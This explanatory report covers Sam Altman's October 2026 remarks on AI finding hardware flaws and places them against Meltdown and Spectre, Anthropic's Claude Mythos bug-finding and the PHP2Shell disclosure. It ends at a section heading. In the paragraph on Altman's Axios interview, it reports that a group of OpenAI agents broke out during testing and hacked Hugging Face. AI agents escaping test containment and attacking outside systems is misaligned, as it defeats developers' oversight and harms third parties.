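# Sam Altman's October 2026 remarks on AI and hardware-level security bugs

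## Software flaws, hardware flaws and AI bug-finding before October 2026

In October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that organisations could no longer count on repairing every security flaw as it turned up. Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman*, quoted him on the cybersecurity problem ahead: "I don't even know a dramatic enough word to use." He also spoke of hardware flaws, which EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI May Find Hardware Bugs, and Patching May Not Suffice* (2026) described as flaws AI models could find, not ones already found. The remarks drew notice partly because OpenAI builds such models, and partly because governments and companies were then rushing to fix serious flaws that an OpenAI model had helped find in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web.

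### The vocabulary of security flaws

A vulnerability, or security bug, is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit, because the flaw is hard to reach or the gain is too small.

A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protects only the systems where it is installed, and attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack systems that have not yet been updated.

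That is one reason for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the product's maker first, so that a fix is ready when the flaw becomes public. The software industry's convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, according to the May 2026 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) from Anthropic, an AI company and rival of OpenAI. Once public, a flaw usually gets a CVE, a numbered entry in a shared catalogue, so that people know they are discussing the same one.

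A threat model lists the attacks a defender plans for and, by implication, those it leaves out. A small firm may plan for stolen passwords but not for a team of experts who spend a year hunting for an unknown flaw in its web browser. That is sensible as long as such teams are scarce and expensive. David Weston, who runs AI security at Microsoft, argued in August 2026 that they no longer are. "We said we're safe because this is rare and it costs a lot," he told an interviewer in SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026). Weston thought faster patching was not enough, since it still leaves attackers time to exploit a flaw. He wanted engineers to use programming languages that rule out whole families of mistakes, and to prove mathematically that a program is free of certain failures. Both ideas are promising for software, but neither addresses a fault in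 the chip on which the software runs.

### Where a flaw sits and who can repair it

A computer consists of layers, each relying on the ones below it. The top layer is applications, such as browsers, games and the PHP programs that build web pages. Their makers can rewrite any line and send out a new version the same day. If the maker has gone out of business, the computer's owner can delete the program and use something else.

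The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, runs beneath the applications. Its core, the kernel, controls the hardware and keeps programs out of one another's memory. Developers can rewrite the kernel too, but installing the new version often means restarting the machine, and a mistake in the kernel can crash every program running on the machine.

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and runs its components. Manufacturers can often update it, but many owners never install the updates, and an old router or a cheap camera may never receive any.

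A processor contains microcode, low-level instructions that govern how it carries out some of its work. The chip's maker can sometimes change the microcode to switch off or work around a faulty feature. Designers usually added the feature to make the chip faster, so the change slows the computer down.

The silicon is the bottom layer, and nobody can change its circuits after it leaves the factory. Changes to the layers above it can sometimes avoid triggering a flaw, though they may slow the computer. Otherwise, the flaw remains until someone replaces the chip, which for most people means replacing the computer.

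Some hardware flaws come from the physics of the chip rather than errors in its design logic. One example is Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014. Memory cells sit so close together that heavy activity in one row can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and change the data they store. This may let an attacker alter data without permission. Memory makers can reduce the risk, for example with error correction, but an update cannot increase the spacing between cells.

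### Meltdown and Spectre

Two discoveries from 2017 are the standard example of a hardware flaw and of how long one takes to deal with. Modern processors save time through speculative execution, which means they predict which path a program will take and carry out the instructions on that path in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces of it remain, and a malicious program can use them to infer data it should not have access to.

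Meltdown breaks the barrier between programs and the operating system, while Spectre breaks the one between different programs. Spectre can make even a program written without mistakes leak its secrets. On their website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers wrote that an attacker might obtain saved passwords, photos, emails and business documents. In data centres, where many customers share a machine, one customer might read another's data. The discoverers thought Meltdown potentially affected almost every Intel processor since 1995. They confirmed Spectre on chips from Intel, AMD and ARM, which together ran nearly every computer and smartphone in use.

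To exploit either flaw, an attacker first had to get a program running on the target machine, according to Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018). The flaws could then give that attacker much deeper access.

Jann Horn, of Google's Project Zero security team, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017, according to Horn (2018). According to the discoverers' website, three teams independently found Meltdown and two people independently found Spectre. Several groups therefore found a weakness at around the same time after it had gone unnoticed for some two decades. This gives defenders good reason not to assume that a secret flaw will stay secret.

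The companies prepared fixes in private and planned to go public together on 9 January 2018. But press reports and speculation among researchers were spreading, and Google published on 3 January, six days early and seven months after Horn's report.

Meltdown had a fairly clean fix in the operating system, and the makers of Linux, Windows and Apple's OS X released patches. Cloudflare's *Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities* explains that the Linux patch separates the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs much more sharply than before. Programs constantly call on the kernel, for example to open a file or send a message, and each call takes longer with the patch.

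Spectre was harder to fix than Meltdown. Google warned that no single fix covered all three known forms of attack, so defenders had to combine changes to operating systems, individual programs, the tools that turn source code into programs, and microcode. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, described Spectre in its *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* as a flaw in the processor's architecture that was "not easily patched", though also harder to exploit. Microsoft's hurried Meltdown patches of January and February 2018 for two older versions of Windows contained a new vulnerability that could give an ordinary program full control of the machine, and users had to install another patch to remove it.

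CISA did not say how much slower computers would become, only that the effect would vary with use and that administrators should measure it. Later figures for particular defences vary widely. In findings published by Openwall (2024), researchers reported that one Spectre defence, which clears the processor's stored predictions, reduced performance by up to 50 percent, and said this was why Linux used it only in limited circumstances. For VMScape, a later flaw of the same type that threatens the separation between customers in a data centre, Linux Journal's *VMScape* reported a slowdown of about 1 percent in light use and 5 percent or more under heavy loads. Users can easily accept a 1 percent slowdown, but a 50 percent slowdown leads system designers to knowingly leave part of the protection switched off, a choice that rarely arises with flaws in ordinary programs.

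Spectre's discoverers chose the name partly because they correctly expected the problem to "haunt us for quite some time". In April 2026 AMD (2026) acknowledged a report of another technique that could help an attacker use Spectre on every generation of its Zen processors, but said existing defences still worked against it. In August researchers showed that the main forms of Spectre also affect commercial chips of the newer RISC-V family, as SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reported. Defences built for other chips do not carry over directly. In late September the research group VUSec disclosed another form, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors, according to Kovacs's *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (2026).

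A fourth finding from 2026 concerned the defences themselves. Several of them wipe the processor's stored predictions before an attacker can exploit them. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT showed that an attacker can take advantage of a brief gap between the wipe and the next use of the predictions. On an AMD machine with an up-to-date Linux kernel, they copied the file that holds the scrambled system password in half of their attempts, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. They had told AMD and Intel about the flaw in early February, and the work became public in August.

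AMD released a patch, and its *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to the way Linux implements the defence, which makes it a software matter. Intel decided that its existing advice covered the behaviour. Its *TONTOU* (2026) says the company had seen no complete real-world attack on its processors and planned no further guidance. Intel's position is defensible, since the researchers built their full attack on AMD hardware. But they also defeated two protections on Intel chips, and MIT News noted that the obvious repair might make matters worse on those chips. Eight years after Spectre became public, researchers and manufacturers can still disagree about whether a given variant needs fixing, and in which layer.

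Academic researchers are credited with all four findings. The AI bug-finding that made headlines in the first half of 2026 concerned software.

### Claude Mythos and the patching that followed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would withhold the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which the company rated above that of all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks of use the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering.

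Anthropic described three examples, all in software that its maintainers could rewrite and had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool that many other programs use. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, Mythos had combined several vulnerabilities so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

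Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside partners got access to the model at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation and the chip designer NVIDIA. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

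Not everyone accepted that this was a turning point. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in April and found it stronger than its predecessors but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. In June Epoch AI, a research group, summarised another objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests but had launched without catastrophe. That is a fair point against the more alarming predictions, but it also implies that the head start was short, since a rival had comparable abilities within weeks.

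By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, issued a release with over five times the usual number of patches.

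The situation was different for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had run the model on more than 1,000 such projects, and in its May update it described the progress made on the findings.

| Open-source findings, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities of all grades | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
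| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws the model reported were real, but it rated flaws as serious somewhat too often. The bottleneck was the people who had to reproduce each flaw, check that no fix existed, write a report and design a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company also noted that many of its reports were less than 90 days old and that it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them.

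In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that so few had led to patches. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking the public to trust it. Coordinated disclosure requires some of that secrecy, but it also means that outsiders could not check most of the numbers.

Later figures did not resolve the question in Anthropic's favour. Five months into the project, VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 were fixed. The total appears to continue the open-source count, so it probably leaves out repairs that firms such as Mozilla made to their own products. Most of the findings had also never reached a maintainer, so maintainers could not be expected to have fixed them.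 But of the roughly 2,300 that had been reported and not withdrawn, only about one in eleven had a confirmed fix.

On 2 June Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields including power, water, healthcare and hardware (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A successor, Claude Mythos 5, also came out in June, and from 6 October security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models. Altman had this episode in mind at Stanford when he complained that leaders had patched some bugs and moved on.

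On 2 September, at a G20 meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, Altman told the news site Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, presented the warning alongside a recent incident in which a group of OpenAI's own AI agents broke out during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman expected progress on safety to set the pace of OpenAI's releases from then on, but said things had "gone quite well so far". OpenAI was days away from releasing its next model, Astra, so he had an obvious interest in calling it powerful, but the Hugging Face break-in had already happened. He did not mention chips or hardware in the published interview.

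## The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the day before Altman's reported appearance at Stanford, the PHP project released emergency updates for two vulnerabilities in the program that runs PHP code. The vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, are together called PHP2Shell and could let someone without an account run commands on a web server.

Both flaws are in software rather than chips, and a software update fixes them. They were serious because they sit in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every request to a PHP website uses. The Hacker News pointed out that a site could therefore be vulnerable even if its own programmers had made no mistakes. Both flaws score 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and PHP's developers advised that only updating fully protects a server.

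### A problem PHP's developers had known about since 2024

The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds much of the work on PHP, published the fullest account of the flaws' history on the day of the security release. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) goes back to 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external security audit in years and reported a number of issues. While fixing one of them, about two years before the emergency, a developer under contract to the foundation noticed the first signs of the deeper problem behind CVE-2026-109618.

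Nobody found a way to exploit the bug in 2024. The developers thought an exploit might be possible in theory, but they had no concrete route to one, and they were occupied with other issues whose consequences were obvious. They came up with several fixes, but each had a drawback. Depending on the approach, a fix might break existing PHP programs, give attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or require changes to many add-ons maintained by outsiders.

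PHP's security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree. Its members feared shipping the wrong fix, and the few people who understood that part of PHP well enough had many other duties. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's way of making decisions and its lack of resources. The team has since started moving to majority decisions.

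Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, wrote more harshly that officials took no action in 2024. The foundation has an obvious interest in its gentler account, but that account is also more specific and hardly flattering. The developers were weighing drawbacks that were certain against an attack that nobody had managed to build. That is a reasonable way to set priorities as long as the attack remains difficult to build, but Microsoft's David Weston had said in August that this assumption no longer held.

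### Calif, GPT-5.6 Sol and the first working attack

Earlier in 2026 the foundation had worked with Alpha-Omega, a group that supports open-source security, to scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The foundation credits later reports from the companies Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, not that scan, with revealing how bad the 2024 problem was. This is weak evidence for ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because different people ran the searches and may have put very different amounts of effort into them.

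Calif, a small security firm, was working under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced the programme on 22 June as a joint effort with the security company Trail of Bits. It pairs OpenAI's most capable models for security work with human experts, who review the findings and help write patches. The aim was to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers with even more machine-written reports.

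Calif began its audit of PHP on 30 July. On 11 August one of its researchers, whom the foundation names as Ryan A, reported that an attacker could remotely run code on a PHP server. PHP's developers had found the root cause in 2024.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* states in its headline that AI-assisted researchers took two weeks to turn a bug that had "stumped human developers" into working exploits. The two weeks looks consistent with those 12 days. "Stumped" is less fair, because the developers had spent their time arguing about how to fix the bug, and there is no sign that they had spent two years trying to exploit it.

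In *Patch the Planet*, a second statement published on 21 October, OpenAI wrote that the security firm Calif "identified a critical flaw using GPT‑5.6 Sol", which is more exact than the headlines. Calif's staff chose to audit PHP, ran the work and reported the result to the maintainers. According to Greig, Calif also credited a further researcher with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit. It is unclear how much of the work of turning suspicious code into a working attack the model did without help. This matters because a model that is a very good tool for experts poses a different threat from one that needs no expert.

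Others arrived at the same place:

- OpenAI reported the same root cause on 11 August, the same day as Calif, and further ways of attacking it on 18 September.
- Wiz, a cloud security company, reported additional ways of attacking it on 24 August. OpenAI credits Wiz with finding both vulnerabilities independently.
- Trail of Bits also audited PHP, and Greig lists it among the finders. The foundation mentions only the audit.

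The foundation calls OpenAI's report independent of Calif's, but Calif was using OpenAI's model in OpenAI's programme, so the two were not fully independent. The Wiz case is better evidence that several groups had become able to find the flaw at the same time. As with Meltdown and Spectre, that should have made everyone worry about who else knew of it.

OpenAI described PHP2Shell as "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that frontier AI had found it before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. The public record supports this if "found" means "turned into a working attack", since the first known attempt by an outsider came two months after Calif's report, but it does not rule out that someone had quietly used the flaw for years. If "found" means "noticed", a PHP developer found the flaw before AI did.

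### Ten weeks of repairs

From 11 August, the repair was the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. OpenAI wrote that it had "led a coalition" over those two months, but said in the same paragraph that PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. Wiz, Cloudflare and others supplied research and technical help, and prepared protections that could go live when the flaws became public.

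The security team also used AI in the repair, though in a smaller role. It uses AI to check incoming reports and group those that share a cause, and it had added an OpenAI tool, Daybreak Red, to test whether reports are valid and exploits work. "A person makes every call and works on every patch," the foundation wrote.

AI can save security teams work, but it also creates some of that work. The foundation said that AI-assisted research had brought its security team far more reports than before. Since 1 July the team had published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, which is more than six for each CVE. The team had to check all of these while the two most serious vulnerabilities in PHP awaited a fix.

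The foundation had created a new security team in May, then hired Alexandre Daubois in July to handle reports and Daniel Scherzer in September to harden PHP against attack. But EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) stressed how few people supported the language, and a Reuters report from the same week said the foundation had one full-time employee. Most of the people who work on PHP are contractors and volunteers.

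The disclosure plan was to give the fix first to the companies that host the largest share of the web, and to everyone else on the day of the announcement. This protects the most sites in the shortest time, but any of the many people told early could leak the secret. The target date was 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report and within the customary 90-day limit.

### The leak and the release

On 17 October, four days before any patch was public, Amazon recorded the first known attempt to exploit the flaws through MadPot, its network of decoy computers set up to attract attackers. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) mentions a single attempt. Whittaker (2026) noted in *PHP had a rough week for security* that whoever made it had either stolen the details or discovered them independently. Nothing published so far establishes which.

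On Tuesday 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. They revealed little about the flaws but confirmed that there was something to look for. Calif then accidentally published a video that showed its attack working against several targets and revealed more about the flaws. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the foundation said that they sped up other people's efforts to build an exploit. Several supposed exploits were circulating by that evening. The foundation examined them and found none that worked.

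PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, to Wednesday at 14:00 UTC. They could not publish immediately because they were still packaging the fix for all the systems that needed it, so they announced the time in advance and reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or attacks began. Redmond (2026) passed the notice on to users of a popular PHP toolkit in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages. Scherzer submitted the final code changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

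Early that Wednesday Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, published versions containing the fix. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance on the understanding that it would wait to publish it. The foundation accused it of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties", because attackers could study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment, so this account gives only one side.

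By then people were already looking for targets. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by GreyNoise, a company that watches internet traffic for attacks, dates the first related scan to 08:36 UTC. EconoTimes, citing a joint statement from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reported that PHP released the updates at 13:40 UTC. The first of the two CVE entries went public eight minutes later, less than 23 hours after the numbers leaked.

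Observers disagree about how well this went. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, called the process a model in some ways but wrote that it broke down "at the moment of truth". Whittaker thought the embargo had largely held and that the circle of trust had probably saved many servers. Whittaker's view is more convincing on consequences, since the big hosts had their fixes in time and the foundation saw no working exploit in circulation before the release. The lapses are still worrying because, by the foundation's account, two of them came from companies that were part of the plan, so a future leak could also happen without a spy or a break-in.

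According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, by the next day OpenAI had a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. Under the plan, which was based on the PHP case, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

### Official warnings and precautionary shutdowns

Governments reacted within hours. The US National Security Agency issued an urgent warning and recommended patching, according to *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026). CISA issued an alert the same day calling for immediate patching, and ENISA made the same call for Europe in a joint statement. Five days later, CISA added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using.

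Krazit wrote that many sites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to Greig, who cited an announcement by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways. The hosts of PHP Architect's podcast described governments across Europe disconnecting servers from the internet.

The pages were blank because administrators had taken the sites offline to prevent a mass hack. Popular AI (2026) wrote the next day in *PHP2Shell*, a newsletter, that the downtime was a precaution and did not show that anyone had broken into the affected sites. The shutdowns harmed people who needed those sites that Wednesday, but administrators who had heard that a working attack might be circulating, and who had no patch yet, had few other options.

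Even with a patch available, operators spent the day trying to establish whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package, and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ. Many organisations have a website that a contractor built ten years ago, and they may not know whether it uses PHP. PHP also runs inside equipment that few people think of as a web server, including some firewalls, and the owners of that equipment have to wait for the manufacturer to provide a fix.

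### Exposed, attacked and compromised

CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* refers in its title to a bug "affecting 70% of the world's websites", and other outlets used similar wording. Krazit traced the figure to W3Techs, which surveys the technologies websites use. The figure is the share of websites that use PHP, not the share where the attack would have worked or that anyone attacked or broke into. The foundation wrote that the flaws allow an attack "under the right conditions", and hosting companies that received the fix early had the chance to protect many PHP sites before the public knew about the problem.

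Other counts come closer to the damage, though each measures something different.

| What was counted | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses identified as running PHP | 5.1 million | VirusTotal, in Greig |
| Of those, addresses showing a PHP version too old for official support | at least 758,000 | VirusTotal, in Greig |
| Of those, addresses on the newest versions available before the emergency patches | 85,000 | VirusTotal, in Greig |
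| Attempts to exploit the flaws on one company's sensors, 21 to 28 October | 209,276 | GreyNoise |
| Internet addresses behind the hostile activity | 414 | GreyNoise |
| Successful attacks on those sensors | 2 | GreyNoise |

The first three rows measure exposure. Greig noted that these were not confirmed vulnerable systems, and one internet address can host thousands of websites. On the day before the emergency, only 85,000 of the addresses, fewer than 2 percent, were verifiably running an up-to-date PHP. Owners who had ignored every earlier update were not likely to install this one promptly. Cisco Talos, Cisco's research arm, estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. The PHP project's own updates covered only version 8.2 and later, but OffSeq, which tracks security threats, also lists emergency patches for three older versions.

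*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the patches came out. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts the attempts in the millions by 22 October. GreyNoise's count is far lower, but the two may not conflict, because such totals depend on how much of the internet the counter monitors. Neither total is good evidence of how much harm was done, because a single program can make thousands of attempts an hour with almost no effort from the attacker.

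Few of the observed attacks succeeded. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the attackers as having "limited success". GreyNoise had deliberately vulnerable servers online from the day of the release, and the first successful attack on one of them came almost a week later, at 05:14 UTC on 28 October. The second came from the same address an hour and a half later. Two successes in more than 200,000 attempts suggest that most of the attackers were using tools that did not work. Whittaker thought it was lucky that the two bugs were difficult to exploit, and that such luck might not recur.

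However, decoys catch attackers who target servers indiscriminately. A skilled group with a reliable exploit would have little reason to use it on a random server, and the known victims fit that pattern. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that attackers with links to China had hit targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, which led to a breach of a network connected to the US government. OffSeq also lists confirmed compromises of devices from Palo Alto Networks, a large maker of firewalls. These may be the same cases. A firewall controls access to an organisation's network, so compromising 24 of them could matter more than compromising several thousand hobby sites.

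The BBC's Zoe Kleinman compared the matter to an unexploded bomb, while Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, ran on 4 November under a headline in which the exploit "ravages servers". The published numbers are much closer to Kleinman's version. There were some break-ins, at least one of which looks serious, but there was no wave of hacked websites. The title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* sums this up. However, break-ins often take months to come to light, and a competent intruder who got in during October would be trying to avoid detection, so the published numbers may be too low.

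Security professionals were still arguing in December about whether the response was out of proportion. That month, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of a catastrophe does not settle the question. Large hosts patched early, hundreds of owners took their sites offline, and the flaws were hard to exploit. Each of these probably limited the damage, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warnings.

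### November

The foundation disclosed on 21 October, in the statement announcing the fix, that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug two years earlier. Ferreira's headline later presented this as a revelation of the post-mortem. The foundation also described changes meant to prevent a repeat. The main one is that its leadership should now hear much sooner about serious flaws whose repair is stuck on hard trade-offs. Whether that will work depends partly on money. Whittaker called open-source software massively underfunded, and said that bug reports to the foundation were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same, and that large technology companies were not paying for their share of use.

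The October release left another PHP flaw, CVE-2026-115560, unfixed, and its details became public two days later. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reported that the foundation judged that the flaw needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix for a routine release. Almost four weeks later, on the morning of 19 November, PHP was preparing critical updates that should fix it, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

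The updates appeared later that day and fixed seven critical vulnerabilities, each of which could let an attacker run code on a server. One of the seven existed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Administrators who had updated correctly on 21 October therefore had to update again four weeks later. Incomplete fixes are an ordinary software problem, and another patch can correct them.

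## What Altman said at Stanford

Altman mentioned hardware during a conversation, mostly about careers, with students at the Stanford Graduate School of Business. He had left Stanford in 2005 to found Loopt, a location-sharing company. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) reports that he told the students AI would take over "wide swaths" of current jobs, though more slowly than many people expect, and that MBA students tend to chase whatever was fashionable five years ago. A Chinese summary credited to the school, reprinted in Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人Sam Altman：在扩展超级智能的同时保持人性* (2026), adds that he had nearly become an investment banker and had once expected OpenAI to be his retirement project.

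About 19 minutes into the school's video, Altman answered a question about the potential risks of AI, according to RT en Español's *Ni siquiera sé qué palabra lo describe* (2026). He chose to talk about cybersecurity. The press accounts of his answer do not name the interviewer.

### The date of the interview

RT en Español dates the interview to 22 October, and the summary that Sina reprinted opens with the same date. On 28 October, Fore placed it in the previous week. Dellinger's article of 23 October included the video, so the school must have posted it by then. None of this establishes when Altman spoke, because a journalist working from a video may give the date it appeared.

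A difference of a day or two matters because PHP's developers released their emergency fix on 21 October. Dellinger, EconoTimes and RT en Español all describe Altman's answer, and none of them has him mentioning PHP. That omission would be strange on the 22nd, because governments had spent the previous day telling everyone to patch a flaw that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and it would have been an excellent example for him to use. His complaint that cybersecurity was getting relatively little attention would also have been odd that day.

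Both oddities would be explained if Altman spoke before the release, when coordinated disclosure would have kept him from mentioning the flaws. He therefore seems somewhat more likely to have been recorded before the release, but this is an inference from reports that quote only parts of what he said. He was willing to talk about PHP once it was public, and it is the first subject he discusses in the podcast episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), published on 29 October.

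OpenAI almost certainly knew about the PHP problem when Altman spoke, whichever date is right. The company reported it to PHP's developers on 11 August, and the student audience suggests that he spoke during the autumn term.

### Altman's argument

Altman began by saying that he did not know a word dramatic enough for the coming cybersecurity problem, and that organisations, countries and individuals had still not taken it seriously.

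He then returned to the alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. He said people had patched some bugs in response, but many had wrongly assumed that Mythos had found every vulnerability in existence, or at least every one that AI models would ever find. Dellinger quotes him in English as saying that "people didn't really intuit the exponential."

Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, as money does at compound interest. If models' ability to find bugs grows like that, the bugs they found in the spring are a small fraction of those they will find within a few years. Altman gave no growth rate, and people in the AI industry often say "the exponential" without meaning a particular measurement.

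PHP still illustrates his point reasonably well, though it does not measure how much the models had improved. Anyone who took the Mythos scan earlier in the year as proof that PHP was safe would have been badly wrong by August.

Altman then said he expected models to keep improving and to find bugs beyond what defenders normally imagine a hacker could exploit, including some in hardware.

He then accepted that some bugs had been fixed and that security staff were still worried, but thought that "most organizational leaders have somewhat moved on" while the models kept improving. The published accounts contain no evidence from him that leaders had moved on, so this is best taken as the impression of someone who meets many of them. Over the summer, firms such as Mozilla patched rapidly, while open-source projects made much slower progress. Many open-source maintainers were short of time and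 money, though, so their slow progress does not show that they had lost interest.

Altman concluded that defenders would no longer be able to "just patch all the bugs" and would have to "completely switch the defense model", using the same technology as a new kind of shield. EconoTimes quotes him as calling this a "huge safety and security issue". He also said he was amazed at how little attention it was getting.

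Altman's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. A very large number of bugs does not by itself make patching fail, because AI can also help write patches and any one program has a limited number of bugs. Patching fails when attackers find and use flaws faster than owners install fixes, or when a patch cannot reach the flaw. Altman's complaint about leaders concerns the first problem, speed. His hardware example could have illustrated the second, but he does not use it that way in the published quotations. Dellinger gives Altman's reasons as the progress of the models and the slowness of their targets, and does not include hardware.

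It is even less clear what Altman meant by the shield. He might have meant AI that finds and repairs flaws before a product goes on sale, or AI that monitors a network and blocks attacks as they happen. Either could help protect software. Repair before sale comes too late for a chip that is already inside millions of computers, but monitoring might still stop an attacker's program from running. That would have been useful against Meltdown and Spectre, which both depended on such a program. However, the monitoring software might have to run on the same faulty chip, and would then depend on the hardware it was supposed to protect.

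### The wording of the hardware remark

Altman said, roughly, that models would be able to find crazy bugs outside the normal threat model of what people think a hacker can do, such as wild things at the hardware level, or whatever. The fullest account of the remark is a Spanish translation in RT en Español. This report paraphrases it because translating it back into English may not reproduce his words. Dellinger quotes most of the rest of the answer in English but not this part, and EconoTimes only paraphrases it.

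RT is a Russian state broadcaster and used a headline promising shocking revelations, so its Spanish translation deserves some suspicion. However, RT and Dellinger both quote the sentences about patching and the shield, and the two versions have the same meaning. The Spanish also keeps spoken hedges like "sort of" that the English quotation lacks. That makes it more likely that the throwaway ending of the hardware remark, "lo que sea", reflects something Altman said.

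The ending matters because the remark can be read in two ways. Altman may have been predicting that AI models will find serious hardware flaws at some point, or he may have been letting slip that OpenAI or somebody else has already found such flaws.

Altman's remark is much better read as a forecast than as a report of a secret discovery. RT en Español introduces it with verbs in the future tense, and EconoTimes writes that models "could surface hardware weaknesses". Neither is conclusive, because the journalists chose the tense, and RT's quotation starts only at the verb "to find". But Altman was explaining why the bugs of the spring were not the last ones, and for that he needed an example of what might come next. He also ended the example with "or whatever", which people usually say when they are offering a loose illustration. He would probably have chosen his words more carefully if he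 were describing a secret discovery.

Nothing in Altman's published words suggests he was thinking of something he had seen. He may have been, since he runs a company with unreleased models.

### What "outside the threat model" means

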